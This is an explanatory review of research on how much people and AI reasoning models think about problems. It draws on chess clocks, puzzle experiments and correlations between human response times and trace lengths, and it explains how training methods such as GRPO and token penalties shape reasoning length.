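Chess provides a test outside the laboratory, with well-practised players. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12 million games from the website Lichess. Each player has a clock that runs during their own turns, and loses if it runs out, so time spent on one move is unavailable for later ones.

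The researchers used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the benefit of thinking in each position. They compared the best move it found in a very shallow search with the best move it found in a search about 15 moves deep, counting each player's moves separately. The benefit was the difference between the two moves in the probability of winning, so it was zero if both searches led to the same move.

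At all 11 time limits, players thought longer when thinking had a larger benefit. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when thinking could raise the chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it could add nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was slightly stronger among better players.

Thinking can be worth the time even when it does not change a player's move, because players cannot know beforehand whether it will. Russek and colleagues therefore also estimated the expected benefit of thinking, which is high when several moves look similar in value and their true values are uncertain. Expected benefit predicted thinking time better than actual benefit did. Even in positions where a deeper search left the best move unchanged, players thought longer if the expected benefit was higher.

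To measure what players lost by thinking longer, the researchers used the games to calculate how much a player's chance of winning fell as time ran down. Each additional second reduced that chance by more than the last, and the reduction was larger when the clock was already low. A player who weighed these losses against the benefit of thinking would spend more time as the benefit rose, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and would think longer in games with more time. Players' average times showed both patterns.

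Within a given type of game, players matched the calculated policy less closely. The policy moves faster as the clock runs down, but players were less sensitive to the time left and were slowest in the middle of the game. They may start quickly because they have prepared their openings. The initial time limit also affected how long they thought, even after the researchers accounted for the time remaining, the position and the benefit of thinking, though it should have made no difference. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical thinking time for each kind of position and time limit, and reuse it.

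Part of the pattern could have other explanations. People generally take longer to choose when they have more options or the choice is harder, and positions with these features may also have a high benefit of computation. That could explain why thinking time rises with the benefit and then flattens, but not why it changes with the time limit. The positions were not assigned at random, so players could also be reacting to signs of danger on the board that usually mean thinking will help.

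### Calculation or learned habit

People's behavior could fit the theory even if they don't calculate the value of thinking. Because that calculation would itself take effort, Kool and colleagues propose a simpler mechanism in their 2018 review. People could learn from experience how much reward habit and planning have each brought in a task, subtract a fixed amount for the effort of planning, and use whichever has the higher value. They would then plan more where planning has been worth the effort, without estimating its benefit each time.

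The proposal falls between cost-benefit weighing and a trained-in trade-off. A person could slowly learn the payoff from planning, yet respond at once to a cue that multiplies every reward by five. If the chess players do reuse typical thinking times, they are closer to following a fixed policy with a separate setting for each time limit. People may therefore adjust to some changes immediately and to others only after practice. Varying the stakes from trial to trial would detect the immediate adjustment, but would not show how people respond when the payoff from planning itself suddenly changes.

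## Whether harder problems get more thinking

How long people spend on a problem predicts how many tokens a reasoning model will write about it. This is the best-known evidence that models think longer on harder problems. But people and models look much less alike when researchers compare successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same problem.

### Problems that take people longer

Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues reported a match between human and model effort in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, 2025). They gave volunteers and reasoning models the same problems, timed the volunteers to the millisecond and counted the models' reasoning tokens. They did not time the models because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on its effort, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains.

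The published version of the work covered seven kinds of reasoning, up from four in an early version. They ranged from arithmetic to ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Within each kind, models wrote longer reasoning traces on problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation within kinds of 0.57 for the model DeepSeek-R1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Between kinds, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort from both people and models, and ARC took the most. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports the same pattern in five other open-weight models.

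The higher figure is weaker evidence because it rests on seven points, one for each kind of problem. A model would score well just by writing a lot about grids and little about sums. To reach 0.57 within a kind, a model generally has to write more about the harder problems of that kind. Even so, 0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and Arthur quotes lower figures for some tasks, 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning.

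The match fits all four explanations, as would any link between difficulty and length. We can't use the human times to choose between them, because how long people take may also come from either weighing or habit.

### Objections in the same journal

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. Hu and Wang summarise the exchange.

Dujmović argued that a correlation between people and models does not reveal a shared mechanism, because two systems, such as a bird and a car, can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a regularity in behaviour that is worth explaining, whatever algorithms produce it. This defends the finding, but it also means that the finding cannot identify a stopping rule, because the four explanations differ only in mechanism.

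Yueqing Hu, the first author of *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, argued that traces may be scaffolding, meaning text that makes the right continuation more likely without recording the computation behind the answer. The reply was that a trace's length can track the effort of human thinking even if the trace isn't a faithful record. This reply is only partly sufficient for a test of cost-benefit weighing, because length still measures how much computation the model used but not what that computation achieved.

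Vankov and colleagues found that changing the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long traces for questions as simple as 2 + 2, and concluded that trace length may reflect a learned template for how much to write. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and follow the main sources of difficulty in the problems. They treated the 2 + 2 traces as a floor effect, meaning that trace length rises with complexity except on trivial problems.

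If Vankov and colleagues were right that more effort does not improve accuracy, the gain curve would be flat on those five tasks, and a model that gave any real weight to saving tokens should write less. But their experiment supports the claim about accuracy only if the effort setting changed how much the model thought.

### An effort setting that changed little

Hu and Wang checked this by running gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort on six of the human tasks. They left out ARC because other researchers had argued that it depends more on vision than on verbal reasoning. On arithmetic, the average trace was about the same length at high effort as at low. The effort setting changed trace length more on tasks with longer traces, but still much less than the choice of task did.

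The correlation with human times also changed little between effort settings. Across the six tasks, it was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Within single tasks, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the model and task, but stayed nearly the same at every setting. Hu and Wang infer that the setting acts as a ceiling on length, while a policy fixed in training determines how much thinking each problem gets. That policy would be a trained-in trade-off or a cue-based rule.

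The evidence for this is suggestive at best. As Hu and Wang say, an unchanged match means little where the setting failed to change the length of the traces, which was mostly the case. Their formal comparisons of the settings leaned towards no difference but were inconclusive. Also, neither the effort setting nor the task put a value on an answer or a token. A low setting might imply that tokens are expensive, in which case a weigher should have shortened its traces, but a weigher could also have been right to ignore the setting.

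Arthur found that the effort setting can matter when problems are hard enough. On a different task, gpt-oss-20b answered 86.3% of questions correctly at high effort and 82.5% at low effort. On the third of the questions that people found hardest, it answered 69.2% correctly at high effort and 53.8% at low effort. An average over many easy questions can therefore hide a larger gain on the hard ones.

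Hu and Wang's results on arithmetic bear more directly on the idea of a learned template. They compared subtraction with addition, three numbers with two, two digits with one, and sums that need carrying with sums that do not, each in numerals and in words. The harder version got the longer trace in 47 of 48 comparisons. A network could detect some of these differences from how the problem looks, since a sum with three numbers is longer than one with two. It is harder to see from the surface that 27 + 48 needs carrying and 21 + 48 does not. Carrying reliably slowed people when the sums were in numerals but not when they were in words, and gpt-oss-120b also wrote reliably longer traces for carrying in numerals.

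This result makes it unlikely that the model is following a crude template, because a template would not respond to a carried digit. But a carried digit also adds a step, so a model that writes out its steps will write one more whether or not it judged the harder sum to be worth more thought.

### Difficulty that does not show on the surface

Arthur looked for problems whose form doesn't show how hard they are. Some patterns of syllogism are harder than others, and a network could learn to write more whenever a harder pattern appears. Arthur therefore used abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. Each question gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations for what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the story ends with the performers having to pass something off as part of the act. The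 better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the worse one is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

Each of 120 people answered 40 of the 160 questions. Since longer questions take longer to read, Arthur removed the effect of question length from both the human times and the token counts. The two still correlated for all seven reasoning models, at 0.23 to 0.55. People and models also tended to fail on the same questions. People were right 82.5% of the time on the questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, which is no better than chance.

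A single trace is a noisy measure of a model's effort, just as one person's time is a noisy measure of a question's difficulty. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of gpt-oss-20b, the model's correlation with human times rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The correlation also rose from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B and slightly for DeepSeek-R1, though the DeepSeek-R1 increase could be chance. Correlations based on one trace per problem therefore probably understate how closely a model's effort tracks human times.

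These results count against a cue-based rule based on a problem's logical form. A subtler cue could still account for them, such as a wrong explanation that sounds nearly as good as the right one. A confidence threshold rule fits the results as well as weighing does, because confidence builds slowly when two options are closely matched. Training in reasoning may not be necessary for this kind of match. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when Arthur asked it to think step by step, and DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 was not significantly higher.

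The match also appears in content moderation, which calls for judgement and has no formal solution. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found that trace length predicted human decision times for all three frontier models tested. People took longer and models wrote more when Davidson held important variables constant, presumably because this left fewer differences to base a decision on.

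A problem can be hard because it takes many steps or because there are many possibilities to keep in mind, and the two affect the best amount of thinking differently. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, separated them by describing ten tasks as machines that move from state to state. To check whether a string of digits has an even number of ones, for example, a solver can read one digit at a time and keep track of two states, even and odd. A longer string adds steps but no states. Lee and colleagues varied steps and states separately and recorded the trace length at which each model was most accurate. On average, that length had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps and 0.23 with the number of states.

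Difficulty that comes from the number of steps is the least informative kind for testing what a model's thinking effort tracks. A model that writes a line for every digit will write more about a longer string and stop when the string ends. It can do this without estimating what the answer is worth, applying a confidence threshold or assessing how hard the problem looks.

Models do not always produce longer traces on harder problems, even on problems they can solve. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a benchmark built from 40 initial tasks, on which models thought more about some easier problems than about harder ones. The researchers tested no proprietary models, so the result may not extend to the strongest systems.

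### Puzzles beyond a model's reach

If models weigh how much to think, their effort should fall on very hard problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al.) reported such a fall in its puzzle experiments. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The fall was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weakest in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

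The simple gain curve also predicts how accuracy should change as trace length rises and falls. Nobody can guess a long list of moves, so the starting chance p₀ is zero. As the puzzle gets harder, the best trace length should grow until accuracy at the stopping point has dropped to 63%. Length and accuracy should then fall together and reach zero at the same difficulty. The models roughly followed this order. Their accuracy declined gradually while their traces grew, then collapsed at about the puzzle size where the traces began to shrink.

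The reasoning traces fit less well with the idea that the model weighs the benefit of more thinking against its cost. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, it often settled on a wrong solution early and then used up the rest of its thinking budget without recovering. A model that weighed benefit against cost would have stopped if it recognised that the puzzle was hopeless or believed it had the answer. Some of this thinking may have been necessary, since a model has to work on a puzzle for a while to find out how hard it is.

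Part of the rise also comes from the prompts, which told models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution. A full solution takes at least 127 moves for 7 disks and 4,095 for 12, so traces should get longer as disks are added even if the model does no extra searching.

One of several objections to the study was that the models ran out of tokens. At ten tokens a move, listing the moves for 12 disks once would take about 41,000 of the 64,000 tokens available, leaving too few to write the list again as the answer, so it would be sensible for a model to cut its trace short. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the collapse began at seven or eight disks, well within the limit, and that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at about the 40th of 255. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

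Another objection was that models fail on long lists because they pick each token partly at random, so small risks of error add up. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 again with the randomness removed. Its accuracy still collapsed, and on the Tower of Hanoi it did so at eight disks, one fewer than before. This result supports their account of accuracy but does not explain why effort fell.

The objection to Shojaee and colleagues' River Crossing puzzle bears more closely on effort. In that puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor can be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The original experiments included unsolvable cases, with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. A short trace is the right response to an impossible puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues now use only cases with fewer than six pairs, and report that most of the models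 fail with just three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Critics also asked why the models could not use tools. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to test reasoning without them. With a programming tool, a model could solve a large Tower of Hanoi in a few lines of code, so its gain curve would be quite different and the puzzle would no longer be hard for it.

The puzzle sizes at which these models failed are a poor guide to where current models would fail. In later mathematics tests by Wang, Motwani and colleagues, effort still fell on the hardest problems for Claude Opus 4.6, but not for Kimi K2.6. Even after the fall, Claude's average trace was longer than the total length the puzzle experiments allowed.

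Claude 3.7 Sonnet settled early on wrong solutions, which suggests that it may have been overconfident. The fall in effort could therefore fit even a rule of stopping once confidence reaches a threshold. It could also come from a trade-off learned in training, or from a cue-based rule that links large puzzles with short answers.

### Right and wrong attempts at the same problem

A more direct way to study persistence is to compare how long successful and failed attempts last. Simple comparisons usually find that models take longer when they are wrong. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, OpenAI's o3 answered multiple-choice questions on oral and maxillofacial surgery in a median of 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 seconds when it was wrong. But hard questions take longer and produce more errors, so the difference would appear even if right and wrong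 attempts at the same question took the same time.

Han-yu Wang (not Hu's co-author) removes this effect in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* by comparing attempts at the same problem. The data come from de Varda and colleagues and the earlier experiments on people that they used. They cover six open-weight reasoning models and three tasks. The tasks are H-ARC, a set of 400 ARC puzzles; INTUIT, a set of intuitive judgements about short descriptions of physical and social situations; and Cortes, a set of questions about relations between things.

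On H-ARC, the models again produced longer traces for puzzles that took people longer, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. In the raw data, the models' traces were much longer for wrong answers than for right ones, while people took about the same time for both.

Wang then uses a regression with item fixed effects, which gives every problem its own baseline duration. Suppose people spend three minutes on one puzzle and ten on another. An eight-minute attempt at the second puzzle counts as short, even though it lasted twice as long as a four-minute attempt at the first, which counts as long. The regression estimates whether successful attempts tend to be longer or shorter than failed ones, relative to these baselines. Because it uses logarithms, it compares durations as ratios, so Wang can put seconds and tokens into the same equation.

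| Task | People: successes compared with failures | Models: successes compared with failures | Difference when fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Cortes | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

All figures are in log units. On H-ARC, +0.24 means that people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle. For the models, −0.27 means that successful traces were about 24% shorter than failed ones. The last column comes from a single regression on people and models together, with shared baselines, so it is not the difference between the other two. The −0.66 for H-ARC (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50) means that the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people.

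On any given puzzle, the people who succeeded had usually worked for longer than those who failed. The raw data hid this pattern because people also solved easy puzzles more quickly and more often, which made successes look short, and the two effects cancelled out. Much of the extra time was active work, since adjusting for how often people edited the grid cut the difference between successes and failures by about half. Some failures were brief and others were not, with a median of 16 edits in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest.

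Cortes is an exception, and its difference of −0.97 is the largest in the table and the least trustworthy. When Wang fits people and models separately, successful attempts are longer for both. The models' figure becomes negative only in the combined regression, which uses the 58 problems that both groups attempted. People supplied nearly all the data there, so their times largely set the baselines. If a problem is hard for models but not for people, the regression can wrongly attribute the models' extra length to failure rather than to the problem. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task.

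The data for all three tasks are also limited to one output per model on each problem, so nobody can compare a model's successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The models' figures therefore come from comparing different models. On a given H-ARC puzzle, the models that failed tended to write more, relative to their own usual length, than the models that succeeded. Successes were also rare on H-ARC, where QwQ-32B failed on 380 of 400 puzzles.

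The failed traces differed in content as well as length. On H-ARC, they contained more hesitation words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length. On Cortes, they were more repetitive. *How AI agents search* found a similar but weaker pattern in agents that look up information to answer questions. In most configurations tested, correct answers came with shorter traces and fewer repeated queries, but the effects were generally small.

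### Patience and the length of failures

In Wang's result, people seem to drop unpromising attempts, while models carry on. This difference doesn't by itself show that people weigh the effort of thinking and models don't, because the same stopping rule can make failures either longer or shorter than successes, depending on how much patience varies.

Suppose a puzzle needs one insight, which has a 10% chance of arriving in any minute, and the solver stops as soon as it comes. Someone who gives up after 20 minutes succeeds 88% of the time, and those successes take about 7 minutes on average. Failures take longer because each one lasts the full 20 minutes. But if we combine this person's attempts with an equal number from someone who gives up after one minute, failures average 3.3 minutes and successes 6.6. Failures are now shorter than successes, even though neither solver has changed how they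 think, because most failures come from the solver who gives up after one minute.

Wang's human data combine attempts from many people without identifying who made each one. A mix of patient and impatient volunteers could produce the human pattern even if each volunteer had a fixed time limit and never judged whether an attempt was going well. The models may just vary less than the volunteers in how long they try before giving up.

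Both limits could also come from weighing. A volunteer gives up time and effort by continuing. If a model's training attached little or no penalty to using tokens, weighing would lead it to keep working on a hard puzzle. Wang similarly suggests that people and models might expect different amounts of progress from another step, or expect the same progress and value it differently. Wang proposes assigning token budgets at random to find out how much the extra thinking helps.

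A confidence threshold rule explains the long failures just as easily, because a model keeps writing while its confidence stays below the threshold. The result fits less well with the simplest cue-based rule. If the wording of the problem alone set the length, a model's right and wrong attempts at the same problem should be equally long. However, the pooled data cannot test that prediction properly, because they contain only one output per model and different models may respond to different cues. DeepSeek-V3 is not a reasoning model, but it also wrote more on the Cortes problems it got wrong, which suggests that ordinary text generation contributes to the pattern.

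### Thinking past a correct answer

A long trace that ends in a wrong answer may have been wrong throughout, or it may have reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested this by splitting each trace into steps at its line breaks and interrupting the model after each step. They added a sentence announcing that the answer had suddenly become clear, which forced the model to answer at once. The first step with a correct forced answer marks the least thinking the model needed on that problem. They call the rest of the trace verbose overthinking if the final answer is still right, and harmful overthinking if it is wrong.

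Most of the experiments used questions with images. How much thinking helped varied widely between benchmarks. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the model R1-VL scored 79.6% when it had to answer immediately and 80.3% after an average of 12 steps. On MathVerse, a mathematics benchmark, its score rose from 26.2% to 52.8% after an average of 46 steps. The model thought longer where thinking helped more, as the theory requires. The 12 steps on AI2D raised its score by only 0.7 percentage points, so a weigher would take them only if they cost less than 0.7% of what a correct answer is worth. At current token prices, that is possible if the answer is worth more than a few cents, so the AI2D result does not refute weighing.

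If R1-VL had always stopped at its first correct answer, it would have scored 88.1% on AI2D and 68.5% on MathVerse. No system could do this, because it would have to know the right answer to know when to stop. The method also counts lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options after each of ten steps would be right at least once 94% of the time.

Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the main cause. A model is much more likely to guess correctly when there are only a few options, yet harmful overthinking was less common on multiple-choice questions (11%) than on free-form questions (24%). Pure guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model might still waver between two serious candidates, and the method would stop it at whichever was right. For this reason, the gap is best read as an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve. In their resampling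 experiment, Zhou, Rong and Lin found a smaller loss when a small text-only model continued from a correct answer.

Methods that end thinking early removed up to half of the verbose overthinking but did not reduce the harmful kind. Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 traces in which the model had reached a correct answer and then lost it. They found that most of these failures came from faulty logic or a new misreading of the image, and few came from mistakes in calculation.

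A model may continue past a correct answer without misjudging the value of thinking, because it doesn't know that the answer is correct. Under all four explanations, an unsure model would continue. If the model was already nearly certain, a confidence threshold rule would have stopped it, and so would weighing the benefit of more thinking against any noticeable price per token, but a trained-in habit of checking at length would not. On the easy puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. This looks more like the behavior of a model that was nearly certain, though Shojaee and colleagues did not measure its confidence there.

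## How training can make thinking length follow difficulty

A network can learn to write more about harder problems even if training never penalizes it for using tokens. It may learn this habit from existing reasoning traces or from rewards for correct answers. Some developers do penalize token use during training, but a network can also learn a fixed habit from that penalty.

### Copying traces

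A model trained to predict the next token of existing traces also learns to predict the closing marker, so it learns where traces of a given kind usually end.

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, starting from scratch so that it had no earlier habits. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising cell. Each operation adds to the trace, so the trace's length measures exactly how much A* searched. The network trained on 500,000 mazes, all generated with Wilson's algorithm.

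The network solved 80% of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, and its traces tended to be longer when A*'s were longer. This relationship disappeared on mazes from a quite different generator. On 100 grids with no obstacles, the network found a valid path on only 5, and some of its traces reached the 32,000-token limit.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how close a problem is to the training data rather than on how much computation it needs. The empty grids are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The amount of work A* does shows how hard a maze is for A*, but an empty grid was hard for this network because it had trained only on mazes full of walls. On familiar mazes, the network wrote longer traces when more searching was needed, even though its training included no reward and no penalty for each token. This result matters more for the question of whether a model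 weighs the value of further thinking.

Developers also make small reasoning models by training them to imitate a larger model's traces, which is called distillation. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether distillation preserves the match between trace length and human response time. On six tasks from the original study, the average correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for six models distilled from it. The ordinary models from which those six were built averaged 0.53. So distillation weakened the match, although it raised average accuracy from 85.7% to 90.0%.

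Hu, Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to the distilled models inflating their output by a constant factor of about 2.44, but a constant factor can't change these correlations. The researchers used the logarithms of trace lengths, and multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same amount to every logarithm. The factor also comes from comparing tokens per correct answer, not the lengths of traces on individual problems. The distilled models must have lengthened some traces much more than others, and not in the way their teacher would have. Within tasks, their pattern of effort correlated with DeepSeek-R1's at only 0.32.

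The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-R1 learned from reinforcement learning to spend effort where the expected value of a correct answer justifies it. Their figures give this little support, because DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but isn't a reasoning model, already reached 0.56. The fall does show that training can easily undo the match, and Hu and Wang cite it to support their view that training determines how a model allocates its thinking.

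### Rewarding only correct answers

In reinforcement learning for correct answers, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program checks them, and training makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. Training discourages short traces on hard problems, where stopping early usually leads to a wrong answer, but not on easy problems, where a short trace does as well as a long one. This difference alone can make length follow difficulty.

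The choice of training problems can affect how long a model's responses are. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a model's responses became much shorter when it trained on one set of questions about images and text. When the researchers added mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning, the responses became longer.

Training that seems to reward only correctness may still penalise length. Many developers penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour. This penalty accumulates over the tokens of a response, so longer responses receive less reward, as *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out. Liu, Yin and colleagues also deducted up to 0.3 from the reward as a response used up the last 4,096 of its 32,768 allowed tokens, when a correct answer was worth 1.

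Length also depends on how the training method calculates its loss, the quantity that training reduces. DeepSeek-R1's developers used a method called GRPO. It gives each response an advantage, which is the response's reward minus the average for its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. GRPO then averages over the response's tokens, so each token has the weight

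advantage ÷ number of tokens in the response

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified a bias in this step. If a 100-token wrong answer and a 1,000-token wrong answer both have an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages the long answer's tokens only a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, it encourages the tokens of shorter ones more. Liu, Yin and colleagues infer that low accuracy lengthens responses and high accuracy shortens them. A model could therefore learn to write more about the kinds of problem it often gets wrong, even if the extra writing doesn't help.

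Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source versions of PPO, an older training method, and found the same averaging in all of them. They then trained a small model on mathematics with GRPO and with a corrected version that divides by neither the length nor the standard deviation. Responses grew under both methods as the model improved. Under GRPO they kept growing even as the improvement slowed. The corrected version prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter. The bias therefore explains only part of the growth in length.

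In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers used PPO to train a model on four olympiad problems that it had never solved, so every attempt received a reward of −0.5 regardless of length. The responses still got longer. The researchers explain this by showing that, with the usual settings, the average loss on a failed response of T tokens is roughly proportional to 1/T, so a longer failure has a smaller loss.

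Fatemi and colleagues disagree with Liu, Chen and colleagues about GRPO, objecting that a longer response adds more token losses to the sum as well as increasing the length the sum is divided by. In their account, penalising a wrong answer makes all its tokens less likely, including the one that ended it, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. But the same update also discourages the model's earlier choices to continue, so this argument doesn't show whether responses get longer overall. They also find that the model learns nothing under GRPO from a problem it always fails, because every advantage is then zero, so GRPO's length bias can only come from problems the model sometimes solves.

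The bias may be small in practice. *R²PO* (2026) reports that, on 100 GSM8K questions, wrong answers averaged 281 tokens and right ones 212 before training. After 100 steps of GRPO, the averages were 295 and 212, so most of the gap existed before training.

Liu, Yin and colleagues also consider the bias minor in GRPO, but find it stronger in a variant called GSPO, which discards more of the tokens in wrong answers, so the push towards short right answers dominates. When they trained the same model with both methods and changed nothing else, responses got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. The rewards were identical, so a difference in how thinking was rewarded cannot explain the opposite trends. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also attributes these biases to how the methods average and normalise, not to the rewards.

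Later methods change how the loss is averaged. Liu, Yin and colleagues multiply each response's loss by its length, which cancels the bias in GSPO. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares GRPO with DAPO, which divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group so that every token counts equally.

### Charging for each token

Rational Metareasoning, the training method of De Sabbata and colleagues, includes an explicit price. If x is the question, y the correct answer and z a trace of l(z) tokens, the reward is

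R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ·l(z)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, with or without the trace, and γ is the penalty per token, which the researchers set to 0.1. The reward is how much the trace raises the correct answer's log-probability, minus the total penalty for the trace's tokens.

This differs from the value of computation. On a logarithmic scale, raising the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, but the second improvement is worth fifty times as much to someone paid for each correct answer.

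In each round, the model writes four traces per question. The researchers keep those that score above the average for that question and train the model on them. Because log π(y | x) is the same for all four traces, it doesn't affect which ones they keep. The comparison therefore shows which traces were more worthwhile, but not whether answering without a trace would have been better, unless one of the four is almost empty.

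De Sabbata and colleagues compared their method with STaR, which keeps traces that lead to correct answers and doesn't penalize length. They tested both on two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The token penalty cut average output by 23% in the smaller model and 32% in the larger, and accuracy rose slightly in both. To test whether the models had learned to adapt length to difficulty, they classed a question as easy if the original model could answer it without a trace.

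| Model and training | Tokens, easy questions | Tokens, hard questions | How much shorter on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, examples in the prompt only | 170 | 210 | 19.0% |
| 3B, STaR | 128 | 195 | 34.4% |
| 3B, Rational Metareasoning | 72 | 145 | 50.3% |
| 8B, examples in the prompt only | 151 | 197.5 | 23.5% |
| 8B, STaR | 129.5 | 202 | 35.9% |
| 8B, Rational Metareasoning | 89 | 139 | 36.0% |

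STaR increased the relative gap in trace length between easy and hard questions in both models, even without a penalty on tokens. Adding the penalty widened the gap further in the smaller model but not in the larger one, where it shortened traces on easy and hard questions by about the same proportion.

Even when the reward penalizes length at a fixed rate, the pressure to be brief may vary with difficulty. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) describes how this happens in GRPO. When every answer to an easy question is right, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by their standard deviation turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Training therefore pushes hard for short answers on easy questions, however small the penalty.

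*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes an effect that can keep thinking length from following difficulty. If wrong answers earn nothing, normalising against the group average means comparing a right answer's length with the average length of right answers multiplied by the share of answers that are right. When two out of eight answers are right and average 1,000 tokens, the benchmark is only 250 tokens, so right answers to hard questions look far too long. How length relates to difficulty may therefore depend partly on how a training method normalises its rewards.

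Kassenaar and colleagues built a system that doesn't use the standard deviation and learns to sort problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model begins each response by choosing one of three modes. A correct answer in the long mode always earns a reward of 1. In the two shorter modes, the reward for a correct answer starts above 1 and falls with every token. The shortest mode gives the highest reward for answers up to about 800 tokens, the middle mode for answers from there to about 3,000, and the long mode for anything longer. On MATH-500, the average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%.

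Answers were more accurate in the brief modes than in the long mode, which suggests that the model used the brief modes for easier problems. But it chose the mode with its first token, before any written reasoning, so it had to judge from the question alone, which a cue-based rule could also do.

### Small networks that pay to think

Before reasoning models existed, researchers trained smaller networks with a penalty for computation. In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017) trained a network to steer a spaceship past up to five planets to meet its mothership. The ship could fire its thrusters only once. One part of the network proposed a burn, and another, called the manager, chose whether to test the proposal in a simulation or carry it out. The network could run up to ten simulations, and its training loss was the error in the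 ship's final position plus a penalty for each simulation.

The researchers trained separate versions of the network at charges from 0 to 0.246. Versions with higher charges ran fewer simulations, and each version tended to run more on harder scenes. With the two more accurate simulators, total cost was typically 11% and 15% lower than with the best fixed number of simulations. Even with no charge, the network did better than any fixed number, perhaps because it stopped once it had a good solution.

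The manager received no information about the charge, although its behaviour looks like cost-benefit weighing. Its inputs were only the scene, the target and the history of earlier attempts. If someone had raised the charge after training, the manager would have run the same number of simulations as before. The charge changed behaviour only through training, so we can see its effect only by comparing separately trained networks.

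In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024), planning used time that a network could otherwise spend collecting rewards. The network moved through small mazes in 20-second episodes and collected a reward each time it reached a goal. A move took 400 milliseconds, and imagining a route of up to eight moves took 120 milliseconds. The researchers didn't program the network to plan at particular moments, but after 8 million episodes of training it was planning on about 30% of its steps.

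The network also planned more in situations where 94 people doing the same task thought for longer, such as when the goal was far away. This shows that training a network to plan when planning uses up time can produce a humanlike pattern of planning. But each imagined route always took 120 milliseconds in training, so the network never had to learn what to do if planning became slower.

### When the price never changes

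If the cost of thinking and the stakes stay the same throughout training, a model that weighs costs against benefits earns no more reward than one that has learned a well-chosen fixed trade-off, so the reward can't favour the weighing.

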